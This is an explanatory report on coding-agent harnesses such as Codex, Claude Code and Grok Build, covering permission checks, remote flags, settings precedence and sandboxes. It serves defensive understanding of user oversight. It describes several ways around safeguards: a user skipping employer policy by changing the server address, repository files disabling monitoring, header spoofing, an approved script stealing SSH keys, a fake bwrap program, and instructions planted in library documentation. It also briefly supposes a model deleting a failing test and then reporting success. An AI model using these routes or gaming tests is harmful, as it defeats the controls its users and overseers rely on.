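# Who Controls the Agent Harness, and What That Means for User-Side Oversight

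## What an agent harness does on the user's machine

An agent harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the program that connects a language model to a computer. A language model takes in text and returns text; by itself it cannot open a file or start a program. The harness sends the model its input, reads the reply and carries out the actions it calls for. Together, the model and harness make up an AI agent. Coding agents are a familiar example. Anthropic's *Overview* of its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a tool that reads a user's code, edits files and runs commands. A programmer starts the tool in a project folder and types a request in ordinary language, and the tool may then take dozens or hundreds of actions before it stops.

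Programmers often shorten all this to "Agent = Model + Harness". *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) calls that a very wide definition, since "harness" then covers everything except the model. The wide definition is useful for discussing oversight because "everything except the model" is roughly everything that touches the user's files. It also includes some of what users take for the model's own skill or caution. When Claude Code's source leaked in March 2026, Fortune (2026) pointed out that the harness tells the model how to use other software and provides guardrails on its behaviour.

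### One request, from the keyboard to the log

Suppose a project's owner types "fix the failing test" into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), a post on OpenAI's engineering blog, describes what happens next in some detail.

Codex first assembles a prompt by filling in three fields: general instructions for the model, a list of available tools, and the conversation so far. Each entry in the tool list gives a tool's name, description and parameters. The shell tool, which runs commands on the user's machine, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. Codex puts several messages into the conversation before the user's four words. These messages describe which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for approval, repeat any standing instructions from the user's settings and project files, and give the current folder.

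Codex sends the package to OpenAI's server, which turns it into the text the model reads. The server sets the order of the first items and adds its own system message, which takes priority over the rest. So a user who recorded every byte leaving the machine would still not have the complete prompt.

The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call. With a failing test, it will almost certainly produce a tool call, which is a short structured text that names the shell tool, gives a command such as `pytest`, and includes an identifier. The tool call is only a request, so nothing on the user's machine has changed yet, and what happens next depends on the harness.

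The harness then checks permissions. *Inside the Harness* (2026), a practitioner's digest of a longer source-code study, gives the order of these checks in Codex. The request must first clear the rules in a settings file, then any hooks, which are scripts that run at set moments such as just before a tool call. If the action needs approval, a second language model can review it, and Codex can also ask the user. The final check is the sandbox, a set of limits on file and network access that the operating system enforces.

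These checks are code, so they run even if the model misreads or ignores the description of permissions in its prompt. They do not cover every tool, though. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that tools the user adds from outside must enforce their own limits.

If the command passes, the harness starts it as an ordinary process, and the operating system opens files and runs the test. The harness collects whatever the command prints, attaches the identifier from the tool call and adds the result to the conversation. Then it sends the whole conversation again. OpenAI's server has an option to store earlier exchanges, but Bolin explains that Codex doesn't use it, partly to suit customers who want OpenAI to retain no data.

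The total traffic therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. If twenty tool calls each add 5 kilobytes, the conversation grows by 100 kilobytes, but the harness sends 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 1,050 kilobytes, not counting the opening prompt. If the agent reads a file with a password in it, the harness sends that password with every later request until it shortens the conversation.

The model receives the error message and returns a call to read the source file, then one to edit it, then one to run the test again. When it returns a message with no tool call, such as "I corrected the date comparison", the turn ends and control goes back to the user. That closing message is the model's account of the work. The harness separately records the messages, tool calls and results in a session log.

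Some of the data that passes through the user's machine can't be read there. OpenAI's server returns the model's reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block. Codex sends the block back with the next request, and the server can decrypt it. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex calls a server function that replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and the model works from that list afterwards.

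This repair involved the harness and the operating system, which usually run on the user's machine, and the model and the vendor's server, which usually run in a data centre. The server receives requests and passes them to the model. However, Codex can send its requests to any server that implements the same interface, and Brethof AI's *Grok Build review* describes running that coding agent with models from Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own computer. Codex's tool list can also include a web search that OpenAI's server carries out, which a local sandbox cannot restrict because it happens outside the user's machine.

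### The parts of a harness

Codex is one product, and its design might be peculiar to it. The broadest evidence that it is not comes from Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, who read the source code of eleven harnesses, roughly four million lines in all. Their set includes the flagship products of four model vendors (Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe) and, at the small end, Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of about 100 lines. They sort every harness into the same seven subsystems:

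- the agent loop, which alternates between the model and the actions and decides when to stop
- model integration, which assembles the prompt and handles the exchange with the model's provider
- tools and actions
- memory and context, which rations the limited amount of text a model can take in and carries knowledge between sessions
- safety and permissions
- orchestration, which starts and coordinates subagents, further agents that the main one gives a task
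- extensibility, through which users and other companies add capabilities

Any of these can be minimal. Mini-SWE-Agent's entire safety subsystem is a cost limit and a step limit, while Codex has policy rules, a reviewing model and sandboxes for three operating systems. Aider, an older open-source coding agent, deliberately has no orchestration.

Mini-SWE-Agent's reported benchmark scores are nevertheless in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size. The developers reported these scores themselves and used different models, so the comparison is rough. From the scores and the code, Barbaste and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of the code in a commercial harness serves safety, user experience and extensibility, and that relatively little of it is needed to finish the task. Most of what matters to someone supervising an agent is in that additional code.

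*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) also derived a common architecture, using five harnesses and a different method. The researchers first drew up a design for each harness from its documentation alone, then traced every part to the source files that implement it. All five were open, and Claude Code was not among them. Knowledge of Claude Code's internals is generally weaker. Barbaste and colleagues worked from a copy of the source that had been circulating since March 2026, and they warn that the program Anthropic ships may differ from it.

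The table divides the harness into ten parts and shows where each fits in the scheme from *Harness Engineering*, which has seven subsystems and two shared layers, one for the interface and one for session records. The seven subsystems are enough to explain how an agent works, but a finer division is needed for oversight because the part that protects a user and the part that exposes the user's data can be in the same subsystem.

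| Part | What it does | Place in the scheme of Barbaste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt assembly | Builds the model's input from instructions, tool list, files and conversation | Model integration; memory and context |
| Tool dispatcher | Matches each tool call to the code that carries it out | Tools and actions |
| Permission rules | Allow an action, refuse it or put it to the user | Safety and permissions |
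| Sandbox launcher | Starts a command inside limits that the operating system enforces | Safety and permissions |
| Network client | Exchanges data with the model's server and any other server the harness contacts | Model integration, in part |
| Updater | Replaces the installed program with a newer version | None |
| Settings loader | Reads configuration from the user, the project and sometimes an employer | Extensibility |
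| Extensions | Add tools or behaviour from outside | Extensibility |
| Log writer | Stores messages, tool calls and results | Session layer |
| Screen display | Shows the user what is happening and asks for approval | Interface layer |

Extensions include MCP servers, plug-ins and the hook scripts already mentioned. An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that eight of the eleven harnesses support. A plug-in is a package of additions that the harness loads. The scheme describes how a harness works at a given moment and has no separate row for the updater. A user who wants to know whether the harness has changed since they last examined it also has to look at the updater.

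Most of these parts are visible in Claude Code even without the leaked source. Anthropic's *Changelog* entry for version 2.1.251 mentions permission checks, deny rules (which block actions), hooks, plug-ins, settings that an organisation manages for its staff, and session transcripts.

### What users want to know, and what can go wrong

Someone who has let an agent work on a project will want to know what it did, what the rules allowed, and what data left the machine.

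For the failing test, the answer to the first question is a list of commands and edits, which the user gets from the log and the screen. The second question concerns the permission rules in force at each step and any approvals the user gave. The settings loader matters as much as the rules, because a deny rule has no effect if it never loaded. The third question requires looking beyond the network client, because extensions and ordinary commands can also send data. For example, a test can contact a remote server directly, without going through the harness.

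Problems can come from the model, an outsider, or the harness itself. The model might delete the failing test instead of repairing the code and then report success. An outsider might plant instructions in the documentation of a downloaded library, knowing that the harness will copy them into the prompt when the agent reads the file. The harness might cause problems through a bug or through something its vendor chose to build.

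The harness is a large part of the user's defence against a careless model or a hostile outsider, and its log is much of the evidence. A fault in the harness puts both in doubt, and the fault can be an ordinary bug. For example, Anthropic says version 2.1.251 of Claude Code fixed two search tools that had not applied the user's deny rules to files reached through a symbolic link, which is a shortcut from one place on the disk to another. Before the fix, a user could have written the correct rule and still not been protected by it.

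A more serious case arose in July 2026 with Grok Build, a coding agent from the company formerly called xAI, now part of SpaceX. Willison reported in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that running the tool in a folder could upload the entire folder to the company's cloud storage. One user who ran it in a home directory saw it upload SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and a password manager's database. The company disabled the feature after complaints. The upload required neither a misbehaving model nor an attacker. Because the harness performed it without a tool call, even a perfect list of the model's tool calls would omit it.

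### Which harnesses publish their source

Whether users can inspect these parts depends first on whether the vendor publishes the source code, which some but not all vendors do in 2026.

OpenAI develops Codex in a public repository. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* says Codex is licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. In July, Barbaste and colleagues still counted Codex among the openly developed harnesses.

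Claude Code is closed source. On its *Legal and compliance* page, as of November 2026, Anthropic reserves all rights and forbids companies that offer Claude Code inside their own products from modifying the binary, the compiled file that users install. The March leak did not change those terms, and the leaked copy becomes less informative with each release.

Grok Build is harder to classify. Within hours of disabling the uploads, the company released the code under Apache 2.0. According to IT之家's *上传用户代码事件后，马斯克宣布开源Grok Build编程AI智能体工具* (2026), a Chinese news report, the release covered prompt building, tool dispatch, the tools themselves, the terminal display and the extension system. Brethof AI confirmed the licence on 15 October and added that the repository is a mirror of private code, that the company synchronises it every few weeks, and that outsiders cannot contribute to it.

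SpaceX acquired Cursor, a popular AI code editor, in August. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November that Cursor is now called Grok Build and keeps its own harness. *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026) adds that Cursor's harness now runs the terminal tool as well. Cursor's terminal product was closed in July, and it is unclear whether SpaceX has published the source of the combined harness. The code from the summer is therefore not a reliable guide to Grok Build as of December 2026.

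For harnesses beyond these three, the latest broad survey is by Barbaste and colleagues, dated 10 July 2026, five days before Grok Build's release. They list Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, OpenHands, Cline, Goose and Alibaba's Qwen Code as open, and GitHub's Copilot CLI, Amazon's Kiro CLI and Sourcegraph's Amp as closed. Google has moved towards the closed group. Its Gemini CLI is open under Apache 2.0, but in June Google ended the service for consumers and replaced it with Antigravity CLI, whose source it has not published.

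## Who can change what the harness does

Controlling a harness means being able to decide which code runs, which settings that code uses, and what it reports to whom. Different people can hold these powers. For example, a user may write the permission rules while the vendor writes the code that interprets them.

A person can own a computer without controlling the harness that runs on it. Someone who buys a laptop and installs Claude Code has no say in what Anthropic's next release does. Anthropic acknowledges in its guide to managed settings that a developer with administrator rights on an employer's laptop can edit the policy file the employer put there. A licence to change the code doesn't guarantee control either. Apache 2.0 permits anyone to change Codex, but a person who installs OpenAI's compiled release and accepts every update runs whatever OpenAI chose. Access to the source lets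 a reader work out what the code can do, but somebody else may still decide which code runs. For example, anyone can read the Grok Build code from the summer, but only the company decides what goes into the program it ships.

### What the vendor can change

The vendor's most obvious way to change what the harness does is a new release, which can alter the effect of a rule the user wrote long ago. For example, Anthropic's changelog for 9 November 2026 says that tool calls made by mods, which are add-ons that a user or Claude can write, no longer raise a permission prompt, even where the user has a rule that the harness must ask first. Deny rules and the organisation's policy still apply. A user who updated that day therefore had less protection afterwards, even though their settings file had not changed. Releases are frequent, with changelog entries for seven dates between 30 October and 10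 November.

The vendor also writes the standing instructions that the model receives. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, though users can append their own text to it. OpenAI's server adds a system message to Codex's prompts, so OpenAI can change that message without changing anything on the user's machine.

Remote flags give the vendor a similar power over the harness itself. A remote flag is a value that an installed program fetches from the vendor's server and that changes the program's behaviour without an update. Developers typically ship a release that contains both the old and new behaviour and a check on a named flag. When the program starts, it fetches the current values, which can differ between accounts, and runs the behaviour they select. The vendor can later change the behaviour by editing the value on the server, and the change takes effect at the next fetch.

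Anthropic's *Environment variables*, a reference page for Claude Code, lists thirteen features that need this fetch. Most are conveniences, such as importing settings or commenting on a document, but two affect permissions. On several paid plans, a fetched flag lets sessions start in auto mode, in which a classifier evaluates actions that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. Another flag lets the extension for VS Code, a code editor, read the user's settings files when it picks the starting permission mode.

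Users can stop the fetch by turning off telemetry, which has this as a side effect, or by setting a variable that Anthropic added in a 6 November release to stop flag fetching alone. Every flag then takes its built-in default, and the user loses the listed features. The same release also changed auto mode for people who have turned off flags or telemetry. If Anthropic's server can't check an action, Claude Code now asks the user or refuses, instead of falling back on the classifier built into the program. Another variable restores the old behaviour, but users would have to read the release notes closely to learn of it.

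A remote flag can also protect users. SpaceX used one to stop Grok Build's uploads, which was far quicker than waiting for everyone to update. But a vendor can use the same mechanism to turn on a harmful feature within hours, as quickly as it can withdraw one.

Codex's model catalogue is another, less obvious way to change what the harness does. It describes each model, including how much text the model can take in. According to *Codex CLI Model Catalogue Architecture* (2026), Codex starts from a copy compiled into the program, replaces entries with data it fetches at startup, and finally applies a local file if the user has supplied one. The catalogue can also select features. In May 2026 a Codex developer, aibrahim-oai (2026), in *[codex] Add model multi-agent system overlay*, proposed that a model's catalogue entry should choose between two versions of the subagent system. For a new session,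 the entry would take priority over the user's local feature flags. OpenAI's automated code reviewer pointed out that an entry could therefore turn on version 2 for a user who had disabled it.

The developers closed that proposal, so by itself it shows only a design they considered. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, describes much the same effect in practice. The catalogue had assigned at least two models to version 2, and the user got the version 1 controls back by supplying a local catalogue. That file is a static copy of the whole catalogue, so the user has to rebuild it whenever OpenAI updates its model data. This is one person's report, but it is consistent with the layers described above.

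### Two users with identical files

To test the definition, suppose two people install the same version of a harness, with identical program files and settings. A vendor employee then turns on a flag for one of them. Once that person's harness next fetches its flags, their agent runs commands after an automatic check, while the other person's agent still stops and asks.

The two harnesses now behave differently at the point where a user would want to be consulted, even though both installations contain the same program and nothing has changed in who owns the laptops, what the licence permits or who can read the source. By the definition used here, the vendor exercised control over both users because it decided which branch of the code runs for each. This would not count as control if the word meant only owning the machine, holding a licence or having the source, since the two users are equal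 in those respects.

Claude Code's starting mode can change between sessions on the same machine without the user changing anything. Anthropic explains that in the first session after a fresh install, Claude Code may not have its flags yet and can start in manual mode on a plan that normally starts in auto mode. It fetches the flags during that session, and the next one starts in auto mode.

The vendor's power is narrow when flags are simple on/off switches, because each flag can only choose between behaviours already in the code. This is a good argument for publishing the source, since a reader can then list the flags and study both branches of each. But the source doesn't show which values a particular user received, and it is the same for all 1,048,576 combinations that twenty independent on/off flags allow. To reconstruct what happened in a session, the user would also need a record of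 the values in force at the time.

A better objection is that a user who can refuse the fetch makes the final decision, so the vendor controls only what the user leaves to it. This seems correct for someone who knows about the switch and can do without the features it turns off. Who controls the harness can therefore differ from one behaviour to the next, and from one user to the next.

### The exposure of Claude Code's source

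On 31 March 2026, outsiders got an unusually full view of a closed harness. Anthropic had published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code to npm, the public registry where developers download packages, and had left a source map in it. A source map is a debugging file that links the compressed code users receive to the readable code programmers wrote. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reported that this one pointed to an archive of the complete source on Anthropic's cloud storage.

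Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the file and posted about it. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, dates the release itself to 30 March and puts the exposed code at over 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic pulled the package promptly, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub.

Anthropic confirmed the exposure to Axios and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved. Axios also cites an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the code contained dozens of flags for capabilities that looked finished but had not shipped. This was the second leak of Claude Code's source in just over a year. In an earlier episode, Anthropic had sent a takedown notice after outside developers reverse-engineered the program. Copies of the leaked code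 remained after the package was removed.

Most of the other widely repeated findings rest on outsiders' readings of those copies. Even the number of flags depends on what the reader counts. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline*, a chapter of an online book about the code, counts 89 build-time flags. Anthropic sets the value of such a flag when it builds a release, and nobody can change it from a server afterwards. According to *Inside Claude Code*, several features had flags fixed at "false" in the published version, including Kairos, an agent that would run permanently in the background. Anthropic would have to ship a new release to turn Kairos on. Build-time flags therefore give the vendor no more power than releases already do, although they attracted much of the press attention.

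Only runtime flags allow remote control. *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands*, another outside reading, describes a set that Claude Code loads at startup from GrowthBook, a commercial service for managing flags. Anthropic's documentation supports this, since it lists `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK` among the variables that stop the fetch. Outside readers also reported that remote settings determine what share of each kind of telemetry event Claude Code sends, from none to all. If they are right, Anthropic can change what an installed copy reports as well as what it does.

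Readers of the code also described two measures against copying. When a remote flag was on, Claude Code could ask Anthropic's server to add fake tool definitions to the prompt, so a competitor who recorded the traffic to train a model would collect the fake tools along with the real ones. The program could also attach a short computed code to each request, which would let the server check that the request came from the official client. Both descriptions are specific and plausible, but they are based on one version of the code and provide little evidence of whether either measure was active for ordinary users, then or now.

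### Administrators, project authors and the agent

At work, a company's administrator can also change what the harness does. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two ways to do this in Codex. Managed defaults set the starting values, which the user can change during a session, but Codex restores them at the next launch. Requirements set limits that the user can't override. They can restrict the sandbox and approval settings, stop Codex from reading chosen files, and disable all MCP servers outside an approved list.

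OpenAI applies such requirements to its own staff. In a post on its internal setup, OpenAI (2026) describes a rule that keeps Codex inside a sandbox and another that blocks all requests to the text-sharing site Pastebin. Its administrators also turn on logging of users' prompts. When a security tool raises an alarm, an AI system consults the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. Here the employer decides what the harness reports about the user.

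These limits apply only if they reach the user's device. When Codex gets its requirements from OpenAI's cloud, it looks for a valid stored copy, then tries to fetch a new one. If neither works, Codex continues without the cloud requirements, according to OpenAI. Anthropic calls the equivalent in Claude Code "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a device the organization doesn't manage, a user can bypass it without administrator rights, for example by setting a different server address in the shell, which makes Claude Code skip the fetch. Administrators who want more certainty can install the policy through the operating system or set Claude Code to exit when it can't get fresh settings.

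A cloud policy can include hooks as well as restrictions. Hooks run commands on every developer's machine, and Claude Code checks for new settings every hour. Anthropic's guide describes a dialog in which the developer must approve any hook before it takes effect, but according to the changelog entry for 31 October 2026, Anthropic dropped this prompt for Team and Enterprise logins. An organisation's owner can now run a command on these users' computers without their agreement. This may be normal on a company laptop, where administrators have long installed software remotely, but it is less clearly acceptable on a contractor's own machine.

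Project authors can also influence what the harness does, because a downloaded project can contain settings for it. This creates a vulnerability if those settings take effect before the user has consented to anything. In the worst case, opening a folder to look at some code would run an attacker's hook or pre-approve the attacker's commands.

Both vendors defend against this by asking whether the user trusts the folder. Codex ignores a project's settings, hooks and rules until the user says yes. Claude Code applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, since these only tighten the limits, but applies allow rules and most environment variables only after the user trusts the folder.

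Even then, a project can't change some settings. In Codex, it can't redirect the user's credentials or switch the model provider, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. In Claude Code, it can't turn on telemetry export or choose where the data goes. But Anthropic notes that a project can turn some of that export off unless the administrator or the user has set the same variable somewhere that takes precedence over the project's settings. So if an employer forgets to do this, a file in a repository can turn off part of its monitoring.

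Anthropic has had to fix gaps in the defences. It reports that before version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, any settings file, including one shared through a repository, could switch on bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. In November Anthropic closed another gap that had let a project or plug-in switch auto mode's server-side check back on after the user had switched it off.

People who write extensions have more direct control, since their code runs on the user's machine and they can change it in their own updates. An agent that can write to the harness's settings can loosen its own limits, which is why Claude Code asks the user before Claude's file tools edit the settings files.

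### Which setting wins

Because many parties can write settings, the harness needs a rule for resolving conflicts. The table shows the order of precedence that OpenAI's *Config basics* and Anthropic's documentation give for settings that hold a single value, such as the sandbox mode.

| Priority | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Administrator's requirements, as limits on the values below | Administrator's managed settings |
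| 2 | Command line | Command line |
| 3 | Named profile chosen at launch | User's private settings for this project |
| 4 | Project's files, if the user trusts the project | Project's shared settings |
| 5 | User's general settings | User's general settings |
| Lowest | System file, then built-in defaults | Built-in defaults |

In both products, a project's settings override the user's general ones. This makes sense for a team that wants everyone to use the same model, but it can surprise a cautious user.

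Suppose a Codex user has chosen the `read-only` sandbox in their general settings, so commands can't modify files. They download a project whose configuration file specifies `danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox. Their employer's requirements permit only `read-only` and `workspace-write`, which allows changes inside the project folder.

Codex ignores the project's file until the user trusts the project, so the sandbox stays at `read-only`. Once they trust it, the project's setting overrides the user's, and the requested value becomes `danger-full-access`. The employer's requirements forbid that value, so Codex falls back to a compatible one and tells the user. OpenAI promises only that the fallback will be compatible, and both permitted values are, so the user may end up with a looser sandbox than the one they chose. They can keep `read-only` by setting it on the command line, which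 overrides the project's file. Without the employer's requirements, trusting the project would have removed the sandbox.

Permission rules work differently, because the harness combines them. In both Claude Code and Codex, the most restrictive rule for a command applies. Suppose a Claude Code user allows `git push`, which sends code to a shared server, while the project has an ask rule for it and the administrator denies it. Claude Code refuses the command. If the administrator removes the deny rule, the project's ask rule still overrides the user's allow rule, so Claude Code asks the user for approval.

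With rules of this kind, any party can add restrictions but none can remove another's. The protection is weaker for actions that no deny or ask rule covers, because a user's allow rule takes effect alongside the administrator's unless the administrator has set Claude Code to ignore everyone else's permission rules.

It can be hard to tell which file a setting came from. Claude Code's `/status` command lists the settings files it loaded, but Anthropic cautions that it doesn't show which file supplied each value. A user who finds an unexpected setting has to open the files and apply the order of precedence by hand.

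### Whether subscribers can use another harness

A user who dislikes this could switch to another harness and keep the same model, but Anthropic's paying customers found in early 2026 that switching also depended on Anthropic.

Anthropic charges a flat monthly fee for Claude subscriptions but bills for each request made through the API, the interface for other companies' software. OpenCode, an open-source harness, let people use it with their subscriptions. According to VentureBeat, it sent headers that falsely identified it to Anthropic's server as Claude Code. Anthropic blocked such connections in January.

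Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, gave the reasons in a public thread that PiunikaWeb (2026) summarised. Harnesses that posed as the official client broke the terms of service. They also produced unusual traffic without the normal telemetry, which made it harder to debug problems, set usage limits and support customers. Shihipar pointed developers to the API and said Anthropic had lifted bans imposed on some users by mistake. OpenCode responded with a release that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions.

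*Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a timeline on a personal blog, records that Anthropic then wrote the restriction into its consumer terms in February, and that Google blocked subscribers who used its models in a similar way. OpenAI instead officially supported several outside harnesses. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agents, starting with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

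The economic reason is strong. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) points out that a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while an autonomous agent can generate thousands of requests. A flat fee set for a person's use will not cover an agent's for long. But heavy use can also come from Claude Code, so cost alone would justify a usage limit more readily than a ban on particular programs.

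The complaint about telemetry bears more directly on control. For Anthropic, a harness that sends no telemetry is a support problem, but a user worried about what data leaves their machine may choose it because it sends none. Anthropic never prevented anyone from using Claude with another harness through the API, but it controlled how much more they would pay to do so. For an individual developer, a large enough difference in price may decide which harness they use.

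Anthropic has since partly reversed course. In May it announced that subscribers could use outside harnesses again, with a separate monthly credit, but it paused that plan on 15 June. According to Anthropic's help page *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, use through third-party apps "for now" counts against the ordinary subscription limits. An update of 7 October left this arrangement in place.

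## The harness as a reference monitor

Permission settings protect the user only if something applies them to every action the agent takes. Computer security researchers have studied this problem since at least 1972, when James Anderson described it in a planning study for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a program's every attempt to use a file, a device or another program against a record of what the requesting program may do.

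Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must run on every attempt, so that no program can reach a file by another route. It must be tamperproof, meaning the programs it limits can't change it. It must also be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", since otherwise nobody can establish that it meets the first two.

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles for protecting information in computers, and two of them matter here. Complete mediation restates Anderson's first requirement: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder also advised being sceptical of any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This principle concerns the content of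 the rules, which matters because a monitor can meet all three of Anderson's requirements and still protect nobody if its rules allow everything.

### How a harness's permission check measures up

A harness checks permissions when the model returns a tool call. For tool calls, this comes close to complete mediation, apart from bugs such as the one that let Claude Code's search tools follow symbolic links past a deny rule. But many actions on the user's machine don't begin as tool calls. Hooks and extensions run their own code, and the harness makes its own network requests, which is how Grok Build's uploads bypassed the permission rules. A command that passes the check can also start other programs, and the harness doesn't run permission checks on what those programs do.

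Harnesses also let users permanently approve a whole class of commands, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`. A Python program can do nearly anything its user can do, so this rule nearly switches the check off. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

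Whether the check is tamperproof depends on who might tamper with it. A harness and the commands it starts normally run under the user's own account. Without a sandbox, a command can edit the harness's settings, and also its program files if the user has permission to change them. Claude Code prompts the user before Claude's file tools edit the settings, but that prompt doesn't cover edits to the same files by a script the user approved for another reason.

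The vendor can also change the check, through releases and remote flags. Such updates don't break the requirement as Anderson meant it, because Anderson was concerned with the programs the monitor controls, and somebody has to maintain any monitor. But they do matter to a user who wants the monitor to limit the harness as well as the model.

The size requirement is the hardest for a commercial harness to meet. Permission rules are only a small part of Claude Code's half a million lines, but they run in the same program as the screen display, the network client and the extensions, so a reviewer can't safely ignore the rest. Mini-SWE-Agent is short enough to analyse easily, partly because it has no permission check.

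### What happens after the user approves "npm test"

Checking a command is different from checking its effects. In a JavaScript project, for example, `npm test` runs whatever command the project's developers have listed under the name "test" in `package.json`. Suppose that command starts a script, and somebody has added lines to the script that list the user's home directory, read an SSH key and send it to a server. The agent asks to run `npm test`, and the user approves.

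| Event | What reaches the permission check | What reaches the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| The model returns a tool call | The text `npm test`, a folder and a time limit | Nothing |
| The harness starts the command | Nothing more | Requests to start npm and then the script |
| The script looks through the home directory | Nothing | A request to open each folder and file, with its path |
| The script sends the key away | Nothing | A request to connect to an address, then the data |

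The permission check works correctly here but doesn't catch the harmful lines in the script. A more careful user could read `package.json` and the script before approving, but the script may load hundreds of libraries, any of which could contain the same lines. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a command's file and network operations are hard to predict from its text, and that by the time an ordinary run reveals them, the data may be gone.

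The operating system handles all these operations, whichever program makes them, so it is a much better place to enforce limits. But it has very little information about their purpose, and nothing in a request to open a file shows whether the user would want the file opened. A rule against all reads in the home directory would break ordinary tests, because npm itself reads a settings file there.

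Approving a command can leave the user less protected. In its default mode, Codex runs `npm test` inside the sandbox, so it doesn't ask for approval. It asks when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, for example because one of the tests downloads something. If the user agrees, the command runs outside the sandbox. The user may think they are allowing one download, but the approval covers everything the script does.

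### How Codex's sandbox enforces its limits

Codex treats the sandbox and approvals as separate controls. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of May 2026, the sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. In the usual mode, `workspace-write`, commands can change files in the project folder and temporary folders but cannot access the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the limits also apply to programs such as package managers and test runners. The script in the example would therefore fail when it tried to connect.

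The script would still be able to read the key, because the default mode lets commands read files almost anywhere. If the script then prints the key, the harness sends it to the model's server with the rest of the conversation. The harness does this from outside the sandbox, so the network block doesn't apply. The script could also save the key in the project folder, where the user might later publish it by accident. Users can prevent the read by listing private files as inaccessible in a permission profile, but they have to think to do this beforehand.

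Enforcement differs between operating systems. On macOS, Codex starts each command through Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, with a profile that matches the chosen mode. On Linux, it combines bubblewrap, which gives a process a restricted view of the file system, with seccomp, which filters the requests a process may make to the kernel. To start bubblewrap, Codex runs the first program named `bwrap` that it finds in the folders where the system looks for commands, so a fake `bwrap` in an earlier folder could in principle replace the real sandbox.

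Windows had no suitable equivalent, so OpenAI had to build one. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes the options the developers rejected. Windows' native app sandbox suits programs whose required files can be specified in advance, which isn't possible for a coding agent. A disposable virtual machine would have separated the agent from the user's real project and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include that feature.

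The first prototype handled files well. Codex created an artificial identity, gave it permission to write to the project folder, and started commands so that Windows allowed a write only if both the user and that identity had permission. The network limits were much weaker. Codex set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address and placed dummy SSH programs where the system would find them before the real ones. This stopped well-behaved tools, but a program could ignore the variables and open a connection directly. Wiesen calls the limits "advisory", and they fail the test of complete mediation.

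Windows Firewall could have blocked the connections, but the developers could not write a rule for the sandboxed commands alone, because those commands ran as the user. In the redesign, Codex creates two extra Windows accounts, blocks all outbound traffic for one of them, and runs commands under these accounts. The setup needs administrator rights, but the block no longer depends on the program's cooperation. The May documentation lists "elevated" and "unelevated" as values for the Windows setting, so Windows users may want to check which one they have.

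Codex also stops the commands it runs from changing `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` in the project folder, by making them and everything inside them read-only. `.git` holds the project's history and can hold scripts that Git runs automatically, for instance before each commit. `.codex` holds settings for Codex itself. If a command could write to either, it could plant something that runs later outside the sandbox, or loosen the rules for the next session. OpenAI describes this protection for `.codex` and `.agents` only where the folder already exists, so it is unclear what happens when a command creates one.

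The most important thing outside the sandbox is the harness itself. On Windows, `codex.exe` runs as the real user, and only the commands it starts run under the restricted accounts. A harness needs some of this freedom to reach the model's server and save its log, but the sandbox therefore protects the user only from the agent's commands, not from the program that starts them. Tools that the user adds are also outside the sandbox. If the user turns on network access for commands, those commands can connect anywhere unless the user also turns on a separate filter, which is off by default.

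Users can test these limits with OpenAI's `codex sandbox` command. It takes the name of the operating system and a command, and runs that command under the same limits without involving a model. On macOS, it can also log what the sandbox blocked. A user who distrusts a project's tests can run them this way first.

### How Claude Code's sandbox differs

Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but users have to turn it on. The table compares Codex's defaults with Claude Code's defaults when the sandbox is on, as listed in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* in December 2026.

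| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | On | Off |
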